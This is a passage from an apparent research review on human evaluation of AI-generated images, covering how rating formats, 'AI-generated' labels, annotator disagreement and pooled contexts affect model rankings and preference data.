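Changing the question format mostly shifts the overall level of the scores, which are lowest on the five-point scale, but it also changes how the models rank. Imagen ranks last when annotators use the five-point scale or rate word by word, but second when they answer questions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks second in the first two formats and last when annotators answer questions.

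The researchers wrote the other half of the prompts, with the help of a language model, to test particular skills such as counting, colour and spelling. On these prompts, Muse ranked first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last in all three formats. So changing the format mainly shifted the level of the ratings on these prompts, but reordered the models on the first half.

### Which reversals are real

Some of these differences are tiny. Wiles and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which ones to take seriously. For each prompt, they subtracted one model's rating from the other's. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each model. If neither model is better, the two totals should be about equal. The researchers counted one model as better only if chance would produce a gap between the totals at least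 as large as the one they saw less than one time in a thousand.

Counting only significant differences removes some apparent reversals. Muse scores 0.10 higher than Imagen when annotators rate word by word and 0.01 lower when they answer questions, but the second difference is not significant. The reversal between Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remains, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores significantly higher on the five-point scale and word by word, while Imagen scores significantly higher in the other two formats. Three of the six pairs of models have significant differences in opposite directions in at least two formats, and all three pairs include Imagen.

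The test accounts for the choice of prompts but not of annotators, and there is some reason to suspect that the annotators matter. When they went word by word through the prompts from existing collections, they answered "unsure" 44% of the time for Imagen and 41% for Muse, but only 20% for SDXL and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the five-point scale, they were also unsure about Imagen and Muse more often than about the other two models. When they answered questions, they were unsure between 31% and 37% of the time for all four models.

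All four models received the same prompts, so obscure prompts can't explain why annotators were unsure three times as often about one model as about another. Perhaps different people rated different models, or the same people became more decisive as they went along. In either case, the format would explain only part of the reversal.

### Keeping only the prompts that people agree on

Wiles and colleagues also restricted the comparison to prompts on which annotators agreed. For each model and each of the three single-image formats, they found the largest disagreement on any prompt. They kept a prompt only if its disagreement was less than half the corresponding maximum for every model and format. This left 531 of about 1,000 prompts from existing collections and 725 of about 1,000 skill prompts.

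Conflicts between formats became less common. On the remaining skill prompts, the results from all four formats agreed for every pair of models. On the remaining prompts from existing collections, the number of pairs in conflict fell from three to two. With both sets combined, no two formats gave contradictory results, though some showed a significant difference where others showed none.

However, the removed prompts tended to be more complex. In the existing collections, the prompts with the most agreement averaged 54 characters, and those with the most disagreement averaged 173. People agree about "a black cat sitting in a field of grass" but disagree about long scenes, subjective phrases such as "a futuristic sculpture", and unfamiliar objects such as a bottle of Irn-Bru. A ranking on the remaining prompts is more stable, but it covers simpler requests, and someone who writes long prompts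 may care most about the removed ones. Agreement also rose only modestly for side-by-side choices, which were not used to select the prompts. Their average alpha on prompts from existing collections went from 0.45 to 0.47.

### How far the formats measure the same thing

Question formats that give consistent results about models can still give conflicting results about individual images. Even on the restricted prompts, ratings from each of the three single-image formats predicted the side-by-side winner only about 71% of the time.

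Part of this is noise, and the correction for attenuation gives a rough idea of how much. For SDXL's images on the skill prompts, scores on the five-point scale correlated at 0.56 to 0.60 with scores in the two more detailed formats. If alpha fairly measures a single annotator's reliability, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.79 on the five-point scale, 0.86 in the word-by-word format and 0.88 in the question format. The corrected correlation between the five-point scale and either detailed format is then about 0.7, close to the 0.72 between presentation and T-shirt ratings. The corrected correlation between the two detailed formats is about 0.9. Presumably the five-point scale differs because it leaves annotators to decide how much each fault matters.

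But the two detailed formats are not always interchangeable. For SDXL's images on the prompts from existing collections, the same calculation gives only 0.66. Sometimes the cause is the software that writes the questions. When a prompt specified a scene without cars, the software wrote a question about whether there were cars. Annotators gave the pictures nearly perfect scores in the other two formats, but only 0.5 to 0.67 on the questions.

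Wiles and colleagues found that raters agreed less on side-by-side choices than in the detailed formats, with an alpha below 0.5 for 6 of the 12 comparisons. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on Chinese paintings, choices produced more agreement than scores, but that experiment compared whole rankings, each of which combines many choices. Wiles and colleagues measured agreement on single choices, which are nearly random when the two images match the prompt equally well.

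These results suggest that changing the question format can change how image models rank, at least when the prompts are hard to judge. Putting ratings from the different formats on a common scale would correct the difference in overall level but would not settle whether Imagen is better than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### A caption chosen at random

An "AI-generated" label changes what annotators know about an image without changing the image. To measure the label's effect, researchers need to vary it independently of the image's actual source. Otherwise, people may rate labelled images lower just because those images are worse.

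Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, tested how an AI label changes ratings of portraits, using pictures of twelve people. For each person they had a professional photograph and a similar portrait from Remini, a phone app that learns someone's face from a set of photographs and generates new ones. In December 2023, 817 American adults each rated three of the pictures. Each picture's caption credited either an AI tool or a photography agency at random, so many captions were false.

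Participants rated the quality of each picture from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the coefficients that Long and colleagues report.

| Caption | Real photograph | AI-generated portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Photography agency | 5.27 | 5.42 |
| AI tool | 5.07 | 5.32 |

On average, people rated the AI portraits 0.21 points higher than the photographs, and the AI caption lowered ratings by 0.15 points (95% interval about −0.29 to −0.01, p = 0.041). Both effects are small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 1.27, and the caption effect is only just significant.

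The caption seems to have lowered ratings of real photographs more than ratings of AI portraits (by 0.20 points and 0.10 points), but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The results are consistent with an equal drop for both kinds of image, but they don't prove it. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.39, and a difference at either end would be larger than the caption's average effect.

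The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the caption changed how the AI portraits ranked against each other. Long and colleagues' statistical model allowed ratings to differ among the twelve people but assumed that the caption had the same effect on all of them. If the caption lowered ratings of one person's portrait by half a point and raised another's, the model would estimate only the average effect.

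The quality score is also hard to interpret because it averages people's agreement with four statements, including that the photo accurately represents the person in it. Someone who learns that an AI tool generated a portrait has good reason to doubt its accuracy, however good it looks. So part of the 0.15 may come from that doubt, not from people liking the picture less.

The effect of the caption also depended on the question. When participants rated the person in each picture from 1 to 9, the AI caption made almost no difference to how socially attractive (−0.02) or trustworthy (−0.05) they found the person, and neither difference was close to significant.

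The label's effect may also depend on the annotator. People who said they knew little about AI gave lower ratings to pictures with the AI caption, while those who said they knew a lot gave higher ratings to AI portraits with that caption. Long and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, partly because they asked about AI knowledge only after people had seen the captions. If the finding is correct, the average penalty of 0.15 points combines opposite reactions, and a different panel of annotators could produce a larger penalty or none.

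### Labels on food, products and art

Other experiments mostly find that a label lowers ratings, but the size of the effect varies a great deal.

Califano and Spence (2024), in *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, paired photographs of 15 foods with versions generated by DALL-E 3. Without labels, people often preferred the AI versions. Labeling a photograph as real made the food significantly more appealing, but labeling an image as AI-generated did not have the same effect. According to The Food Institute's *New study exposes the power and pitfalls of AI-generated food images*, people who knew where the images came from tended to find the two kinds equally appealing.

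In *The influence of AI-generated versus real food images on perceived value*, Guinaliu Blasco, Belanche and Casaló showed each of 241 Spanish consumers one restaurant image, either a labeled AI image or an unlabeled real photograph. People who saw the AI image expected less pleasure from the food, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. That is about five times the effect of the caption on the portraits (0.15 points, or 0.12 standard deviations).

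But the label and the picture changed together, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each. It may also be reasonable to react more strongly to an AI image of food, because a customer ordering a hamburger wants to know what the restaurant serves, and a generated picture is poor evidence of that. Experience with AI seemed to matter, as it did with the portraits. The gap in expected pleasure was smaller among people who had used AI more. Age and gender made no significant difference.

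The evidence is weaker for products. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article, describes an experiment by Yang, Liu, He and Chu. They showed 276 people a page selling either a power bank or a perfume, with an "AI-generated" watermark, a "human-generated" watermark or no watermark. The AI watermark reduced the perceived authenticity of the power bank page by about half a point, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Across both products, the reduction was 0.27 points, which was not significant (p = 0.144).

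The "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect, unlike the labels on real food photographs. After the researchers adjusted for lower authenticity, the AI watermark was associated with a greater intention to buy. Because the study tested several outcomes and two products, a single p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence, and the safest conclusion is that any effect of the watermark on these pages was small.

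*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University. De Rooij combined 191 effects from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 that compared art people believed to be AI-made with art labelled as human-made or left unlabelled. Learning that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning, skill and creativity, but only small effects on beauty, liking and the perception of basic features such as colour.

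The meta-analysis provides weak evidence that the label can change how pictures rank against each other. The label lowered judgments of meaning less for pictures of recognizable things than for abstract art, but it lowered emotional responses more. Labelling a mixed collection could therefore move abstract pictures up or down relative to the others, depending on the question. However, this comparison is largely between different experiments, which probably differed in other ways too. The bias was also weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online.

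Many of these experiments described AI as an artist working alone. De Rooij warns that this may provoke a stronger reaction than describing how artists actually use the technology. Lee and colleagues also found that people's reactions can depend on how researchers describe the AI, so ratings of images labelled "AI-generated" don't all come from a single context either.

Labels may also affect how people look at a picture. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label or no label, and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. People made more but shorter glances at labelled faces than at unlabelled ones. A brain response usually associated with re-evaluating something was stronger when the label was wrong. A later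 signal that the researchers associate with emotional engagement did not differ between conditions.

The researchers deliberately chose AI faces that people in an earlier test had consistently recognized as artificial. This casts doubt on their conclusion that viewers had no reliable visual cue to where a face came from. The outcomes they report are brain signals and eye movements, and a longer look at a face doesn't necessarily lead to a lower rating.

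### When nobody provides a label

People may still guess whether an unlabeled image is AI-generated, and the question format affects how accurate they are. In the first part of their study, Califano and Spence asked separate groups of about 100 people to spot the AI-generated food. When an AI picture of apple sauce appeared next to a real photograph, 78% of people identified it correctly, but only 26% did when it appeared alone. For sweetened yogurt, people did better with a single image (98%) than with a pair (83%). Guessing would give 50% in both formats.

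People's guesses about whether a human or AI made a picture are associated with how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 readers judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. Half of the readers got 60% or less right. At the end, readers named their favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had also judged whether a human or AI made it.

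Readers believed a human had made their own favourite picture 77% of the time, while other readers believed this of the same pictures 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each reader answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people liking famous paintings and also recognizing them can't fully explain it.

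The difference is large, but it is a correlation. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a human made it, or they may infer that a human made it because they enjoy it. Something else, such as a sense that the picture has a meaning, could also lead to both. Readers named their favourite after all their guesses, so they may also have wanted their answers to be consistent.

Chen and colleagues try to work out whether liking affects guessed authorship or the reverse by turning to Porter and Machery's earlier experiment on poems, in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Again, readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were human-written, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, than to poems they attributed to AI. This doesn't settle the direction, though, because readers may have already suspected who wrote a poem when they rated it.

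Porter and Machery also randomly assigned labels to 466 other readers. Those told that a named poet wrote the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program did. This is causal evidence that beliefs about authorship can change ratings considerably. But the human label included a poet's name, sometimes one as famous as Shakespeare's, so 0.81 is probably too high for an ordinary "human-made" label. The similarity between 0.81 and 0.89 also doesn't prove that the same process produced both.

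The Nielsen Norman Group, a website design consultancy, found a similar correlation in August 2026, according to Pipeline Mag. It showed 77 American adults versions of a company's homepage that differed only in the main photograph. Three photographs came from stock libraries and three from ChatGPT Images 2.0. Ratings of trust and professionalism did not differ significantly between the two kinds. But participants who suspected that a photograph was AI-generated rated the website lower, even when the photograph was real. The consultancy did not test whether this difference was significant or report how many participants were suspicious. Those participants may also have disliked the page first and then suspected the photograph when looking for a reason.

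### Mixing blind and labelled ratings

Whether it is safe to pool blind ratings with labelled ones depends on which images have labels.

The simplest case is a comparison among image models only, because every picture is AI-generated and a truthful label is the same for all of them. If the label raises or lowers every rating by the same amount, it doesn't change the ranking as long as each model gets the same share of its ratings with labels. On a leaderboard such as Arena, visitors presumably know that AI made both pictures, so they all vote with roughly the same information.

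Comparing generated images with real photographs is harder, because truthful labels differ between the two. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, AI portraits led by 0.21 points on average when both kinds of picture had the same caption. With truthful captions, the lead was only 0.05 points (5.32 against 5.27). If ratings with equal captions are a fair substitute for blind ones, a dataset of half blind and half truthfully labelled ratings would show a lead of about 0.13. That matches neither the blind nor the labelled result, and it would change with the proportion of labelled ratings even if nobody's opinion changed.

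Side-by-side choices cancel a shift that affects both images, but not the effect of an AI label on only one of them. In an experiment with 43 people, summarized by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, participants preferred websites with AI images in 60% of comparisons before they knew which images were AI-generated, and in about half afterwards. The sample is tiny, but the drop is consistent with a penalty for the AI images.

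Even when all the images are AI-generated, a label could change their ranking if beliefs about authorship affect liking. In the blog test, 83% of the readers who had other favourites thought a human had made the AI picture *Paris Scene*, but only 9% thought so of another AI picture, *Ancient Gate*. If people rate a picture half a point higher when they believe a human made it, this belief would add about 0.42 points to the average for *Paris Scene* in a blind test and 0.05 to the average for *Ancient Gate*. A label that everyone believes would remove both increases, so *Paris Scene* would lose 0.37 points relative to *Ancient Gate* and would fall behind it if its lead in the blind test was smaller than that.

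The half-point figure is invented, and the argument fails if people believe that a human made *Paris Scene* because they already like it. In that case, the label would correct their belief without necessarily changing how much they like the picture. The correlation that Chen and colleagues found could arise whether belief affects liking or liking affects belief. The randomized experiments make some effect of belief likely, but they mostly report average penalties, which don't show whether convincing images lose more than obviously AI-generated ones.

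Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing the same generated images to two random groups, one with an AI label and one without, and asking a third group to guess whether a human or an AI made each image. If the label only shifts every rating by the same amount, the first two groups should rank the images the same way, apart from noise. If belief matters in the way described above, the label should lower ratings most for the images that the third group most often attributes to humans.

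## Disagreement between annotators, and changes of mind by one annotator

People may react to the same label in opposite ways, but they also disagree when the context is the same, and pooled data doesn't show why. Suppose 100 people choose between two generated pictures of a cathedral, and 75 choose picture A. The split could come from taste, if 75 people like A's warm colours and 25 like B's cooler ones, and they would still do so next month. It could come from knowledge, if the 25 know the cathedral and noticed that A leaves out a tower. Or it could come from unstable preferences, if nobody has a firm opinion and each person would choose A three times out of four.

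### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers can test whether opinions are stable by asking the same people again once they have had time to forget their answers. Suppose 75 of 100 people chose A the first time. If the split comes from taste or knowledge, the same 75 will choose A again. If it comes from instability, and each person has a 75% chance of choosing A each time, about 75 will still choose A, but about 37 or 38 of the 100 will switch, because each person's chance of repeating their choice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

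Researchers can separate knowledge from taste by showing a photograph of the real cathedral to a random half of the annotators. If the missing tower matters, fewer people in that half will choose A. The half has to be random because people who already know the cathedral may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers can't randomly assign age, ethnicity or upbringing, so differences between groups defined by these traits are harder to explain than the effects of information.

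Researchers can measure the effect of context by having the same people judge the same images in several contexts, which Dutta and colleagues did not do in their experiment. But some people would change their ratings even if the context stayed the same. To separate these changes from the effect of context, everyone could rate the images for slides, and a month later a random half could rate them for slides again while the other half rates them for phone backgrounds. If ratings change more in the phone background group, the extra change is an effect of the different use.

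None of the studies below combines these designs, so each leaves at least one explanation open.

### Taste in interface design

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 people compare phone screens, such as login pages and camera apps. The screens were rendered from code written by two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than generated by an image model. Each of 100 screens had four versions, and everyone judged all six pairs of versions for each screen, or 600 pairs in total. They could call one version "better" or "much better" than the other, but could not choose a tie.

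On average, two people picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so Krippendorff's alpha is (0.624 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.248. People split more evenly on some pairs than on others. Agreement was 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login, camera and media player screens, and on 106 pairs the vote was 10–10 or 11–9. Average agreement would be almost exactly the same if every pair had split people 75 to 25, as the cathedral pictures did.

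*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) analyses the same 12,000 choices as the first study and reports the same agreement figures, so it isn't a replication. It adds new evidence on whether people's tastes last. Thirteen of the 20 participants returned to the 106 most contested pairs to explain their choices, and they kept 92.7% of those choices. But they could see their earlier choices and had to justify them, so a blind repeat would probably have produced more changes.

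A better test is whether a person's reasons recur on unrelated screens. Peng and colleagues scored each person's explanations on four dimensions, split the screens' prompts into random halves 500 times, and compared each person's scores between halves. The median correlation was 0.92 for readability versus visual polish, 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness, 0.68 for use of imagery, and 0.53 for light versus dark themes.

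But the two highest correlations are weak evidence of taste. On those dimensions, the score depends on which idea a person's explanations emphasize, so someone who always writes about readability gets a consistent score whichever screens they choose. The scores for imagery and colour do depend on which screen the person chose, but those correlations are typically calculated from only 11 and 7 people, respectively. There is therefore better evidence that people have lasting concerns than that they have lasting preferences.

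If people disagreed only because their answers were unstable, a person's past choices would predict their next ones no better than everyone else's choices would. In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues found that models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than models trained on 20 times as much data from the whole group. This is good evidence that some of the disagreement is lasting.

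In the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues used only eight choices from each new person, and accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.1%. Eight choices are probably too few to learn much about someone's taste. Twelve new users then compared newly generated screens, and those selected with the help of their eight choices won 60% of comparisons. No competing method used the group's preferences without the personal adjustment, so the selected screens may have won mainly because they suited people in general.

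Differences in experience may also explain some of the disagreement that looks like taste, if the 2026 paper describes the participants correctly. It describes a range from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs, whereas the 2025 paper describes all 20 as professional designers.

### Differences between groups

The largest study of group differences in judgements of generated images concerns harm, not attractiveness. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected 35,164 evaluations of 1,000 images and their prompts for the DIVE dataset. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 31,980 evaluations from 637 annotators. These annotators came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found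 the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

The average differences between groups were small. If we pick a woman and a man at random, the woman has a roughly 0.55 chance of giving the higher rating for harm to herself, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding figure is 0.57 for Black and White annotators, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations.

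Small average differences can hide large disagreements about particular images. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the same annotators' ratings and comments and found an image whose prompt involved the n-word. Every Black annotator who saw it rated it safe, and everyone else rated it unsafe. Yet Black annotators' average ratings for harm to themselves were the highest of any ethnic group. Lowering all their ratings so that their average matched the other groups' would have widened the disagreement about this image.

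To estimate how often the choice of group changes a verdict, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each reliably flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining annotators rated safe. This share is hard to generalize from because the researchers favoured images on which earlier annotators were split, and it is probably lower for ordinary images. A group that rates every image slightly higher will also flag some borderline images that others pass, even if it ranks them in the same order.

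Rastogi and colleagues also used a measure that depends less on a threshold, dividing agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black annotators, 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and about 1 for most broad groups. Some groups therefore share opinions that don't show up in broader categories, though a difference in strictness alone can also raise the ratio.

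### Knowledge, experience and interpretation

The cause of the group differences seems to apply to images in general. Wang and colleagues tested whether people are more sensitive to images of people like themselves by comparing the harm annotators saw to themselves with the harm they saw to others. The gap between the two was about 0.16 points smaller for women than for men, and still 0.14 points smaller after the researchers removed the 350 images about sex or gender. Removing 200 images about race and nationality also made almost no difference to the comparison between White and non-White annotators.

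The annotators' 5,372 written comments suggest that some of them disagreed about what they were judging. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", some people described a man covered in blood, while another pointed out that it was described as paint. Elsewhere, some annotators judged the prompt instead of the image. One annotator took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another considered a different image harmless despite its distorted face. Asking the same people again might not reveal these differences, because each could interpret the image the same way every time.

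The comments are an uneven sample, since a third of the annotators wrote none. Wang and colleagues also didn't interview the annotators, so they couldn't ask what a comment meant.

Special training can change ratings too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the annotators' backgrounds. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same project, compared the diverse annotators with people trained in safety policies. The diverse annotators often saw harm where the trained ones saw none, especially in images involving bias. The researchers had no demographic information about the trained annotators, so the difference could be due to their training or their backgrounds.

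The comparison also exaggerates the difference. The researchers took the most common verdict among the trained annotators, but for the diverse annotators they first took the higher of each person's two harm ratings. This would make the diverse group look more sensitive even if everyone held the same opinions.

A rater's knowledge clearly matters in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study of how three disability communities want to be portrayed. The representative of a Kenyan organization for people with impaired vision checked whether a blind student's hands were in the right place on a Braille device, where few people would notice a mistake. Before rating images on the community's behalf, the representative had spent three months consulting its members, including more than 50 people on field trips. Each community's dataset was to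 contain ratings of 300 images from three image models.

HPSv2, a reward model for general preferences, ranked new images very differently from the representatives. Its rank correlation with their ratings was between 0.02 and 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. But HPSv2 predicts which image people like, not how well it represents a community, so the low correlation doesn't prove that people outside the communities would disagree with the representatives. And because each community had only one representative, the effect of the community's shared priorities can't be separated from the effect of that person's own taste.

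### Rating the same images six months later

The same study includes a rare repeat test on generated images, in which one representative rated some of the images again six months after the first round. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. Like Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences, weighted kappa is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for chance agreement. Most changes were by one point on the five-point scale.

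The researchers interpret the changes as refined judgement. In several examples, the representative lowered a rating after noticing an error, such as a cane that made no sense in the scene. But random lapses would produce similar examples, because an image that gets an unusually generous rating the first time will tend to get a lower one the second time, even if the annotator has learned nothing. The overall distribution of ratings also changed little, whereas it should have shifted lower if the representative had become stricter in general. A third round would help distinguish these explanations, because if judgement was refined, the new ratings should agree better with the second round than with the first.

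Repeat ratings are useful because they show how much of the disagreement between people is lasting. Once we remove differences in strictness, the variance of ratings in one context has three parts: real differences between images, lasting differences in how individuals see those images, and instability. Two people's ratings share only the first part, but one person's two ratings share the first two:

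agreement between people = image variance ÷ total variance

agreement with oneself = (image variance + lasting individual variance) ÷ total variance

Suppose several members of the community had rated the images, and agreed with one another at 0.40 (an invented figure) and with their own earlier ratings at 0.54. Then 40% of the variance would reflect the images, 14% lasting differences between individuals, and 46% instability in each person's ratings. Most of the apparent disagreement between people would come from individuals rating the same image differently on different occasions. Someone who rated the same images for slides and then for phone backgrounds might also agree with themselves at only about 0.54, even if the use made no difference.

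One person's ratings are a poor basis for a general estimate, and other repeat tests are small too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and for similarity of meaning in 19. With so few cases, the true rate of identical ratings for overall similarity could plausibly lie between about 47% and 82%.

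### Preferences made up on the spot

Some researchers doubt that unstable answers reflect preferences at all. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models on preference data.

1. Training on preference data assumes that people have preferences about the outputs, that the question captures those preferences, and that combining the answers recovers them.
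2. Decades of research on surveys and decisions cast doubt on this. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they often construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. They may even choose A over B and then give B the higher score.
3. A genuine preference should survive a repeated question, or a change of wording that leaves the meaning the same.
4. Many answers in existing preference data don't survive.

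Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish genuine preferences, constructed preferences, answers given without a preference, and mistakes such as not reading the output.

Their evidence for the last step comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' text replies. They found 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to having no preference, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to mistakes and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view.

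These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general, because the researchers classified only inconsistent answers. Those answers came from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, in which 80% of the scores differed by less than 15 points. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They reasoned that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so they put all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges in the no-preference category.

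Context raises the most doubt about the third step, because an inconsistent answer is evidence against a genuine preference only if nothing relevant has changed. Someone who likes a busy picture on a slide but not on a phone has a genuine preference that depends on the use. Even the PRISM cases match only the prompt, the reply and the model, and a polite "You're welcome!" may deserve a different score depending on the advice that came before it.

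### When noisy answers have a stable average

The main reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that noisy answers can still be useful. If someone chooses A on 75% of occasions, they have a weak preference for A, and enough answers will reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't help when there is no preference to find, or when answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording.

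The arithmetic behind the reply is strong. If r is the agreement between two single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026), six annotators rated 180 images, and their average ratings had a reliability of 0.86. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of only about 0.50 for a single annotator's ratings. For the interface designs, where alpha was 0.248, the same formula gives a reliability of about 0.87 for the average of 20 people. Another 20 people from the same population would therefore produce similar vote shares, even though two individuals often disagree.

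Averages can also hold steady over time. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (2019), ten people judged whether each of 509 image captions was good, and ten others judged it four weeks later. The share of "good" answers changed by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 between two samples of ten people if opinion on each caption were evenly split, so there is no sign that opinions moved. The result is weaker evidence that the averages separate good captions from bad ones, because the changes would be just as small if all the captions were equally good.

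Averaging cancels out people's errors only if they err in different directions. Ghafouri and colleagues have useful data on this from PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that the prompts in each of three pairs differed only in wording.

| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators whose ratings differ by more than 30 | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
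|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual annotators were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor, but their changes nearly cancelled out on the app, while the average fell by 15 points on the reactor. Adding annotators would measure that drop more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The two reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, since only the first mentions ignoring alarms, but the contrast shows that individual inconsistency doesn't reliably predict whether an average is stable.

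Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, which they take as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random error. Part of this difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates most harmful prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but whether removing them would improve a trained model is still unknown.

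### What each kind of disagreement means for pooling

Instability is the easiest problem to deal with, because pooling reduces it as long as the errors are independent. Adding new annotators is usually better than collecting repeat ratings, because it also averages out individual taste. In the earlier example, with 14% lasting individual variance and 46% instability, ten ratings from ten people leave an error variance of (0.14 + 0.46) ÷ 10, or 0.06. Ten ratings from one person leave 0.14 + 0.46 ÷ 10, or about 0.19. A few repeat ratings are still worth collecting in each context, to distinguish the effect of context from an ordinary change of mind.

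Differences in taste also average out, but the average describes a particular mix of people. If ten designers firmly prefer one screen and ten firmly prefer the other, the average is the same as if all 20 were indifferent. That may be acceptable for choosing a single default, but not for predicting what one person wants, which is the purpose of personalized reward models. The data should therefore record who gave each rating. Some annotators should also work in more than one context, so that researchers don't mistake differences in taste for effects of context.

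A difference in average ratings between groups acts like any other level shift, and in DIVE its effect would be small. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated harm to themselves at 0.98 on average and men at 0.77. If women supplied 60% of one model's ratings and 40% of another's, this would create a false difference of about 0.04 points between the models, and balancing the groups would remove it. But balancing would not resolve a disagreement like the one over the n-word image, where the average depends entirely on how many people from each group take part.

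Pooling is most harmful when only a few annotators have the knowledge needed to judge an image. If one person in ten can tell that a student's hands are in the wrong place on a Braille device, recruiting more people from the same population will only make the mistaken majority more stable, and a reward model trained on their choices may score the wrong picture higher. It would be better to give everyone the missing information, as Eldesokey and colleagues did with reference pictures, or to recruit annotators who already have it.

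## What an average over several contexts measures

Recruiting more annotators makes an average more stable, but it doesn't settle which contexts the average describes. A pooled average estimates how much people like an image in whatever mixture of contexts the ratings came from:

pooled average = (share of ratings from context 1 × average in context 1) + (share from context 2 × average in context 2) + …

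More ratings bring the result closer to this sum, but a change in the shares changes the sum itself.

### Two images in two mixtures

Suppose people rate images X and Y on a five-point scale, some judging them as phone backgrounds and others as T-shirt graphics. Suppose also that there are enough raters to make the effect of chance negligible.

| Image | Phone background | T-shirt | Pooled, 30% phone | Pooled, 60% phone |
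|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.62 | 3.04 |
| Y | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.88 | 2.76 |

X leads Y by 1.0 on phones and trails by 0.8 on T-shirts. If p is the share of ratings for phones, X's pooled lead is 1.0 × p − 0.8 × (1 − p), or 1.8p − 0.8. X therefore ranks above Y only when more than about 44% of the ratings are for phones.

Both orders are correct, each for its own mixture, but researchers often don't choose the mixture or even know it. Dutta and colleagues gave each use a third of the ratings, so an average over all of them would describe someone who makes slides, phone backgrounds and T-shirts equally often. In the HPSv3 training set, the balance between instructed annotators and Midjourney users presumably reflects how much of each kind of data Ma and colleagues could get. If annotators aren't told how an image will be used, the mixture consists of whatever uses they imagined.

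A rough estimate of the mixture is often enough to choose between X and Y. A company that expects 50% to 75% of its customers to want phone backgrounds can pick X, because that whole range is above 44%. If the share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, more ratings of X and Y won't help, and the company needs to find out what its customers do with the images.

### Two models with different mixtures

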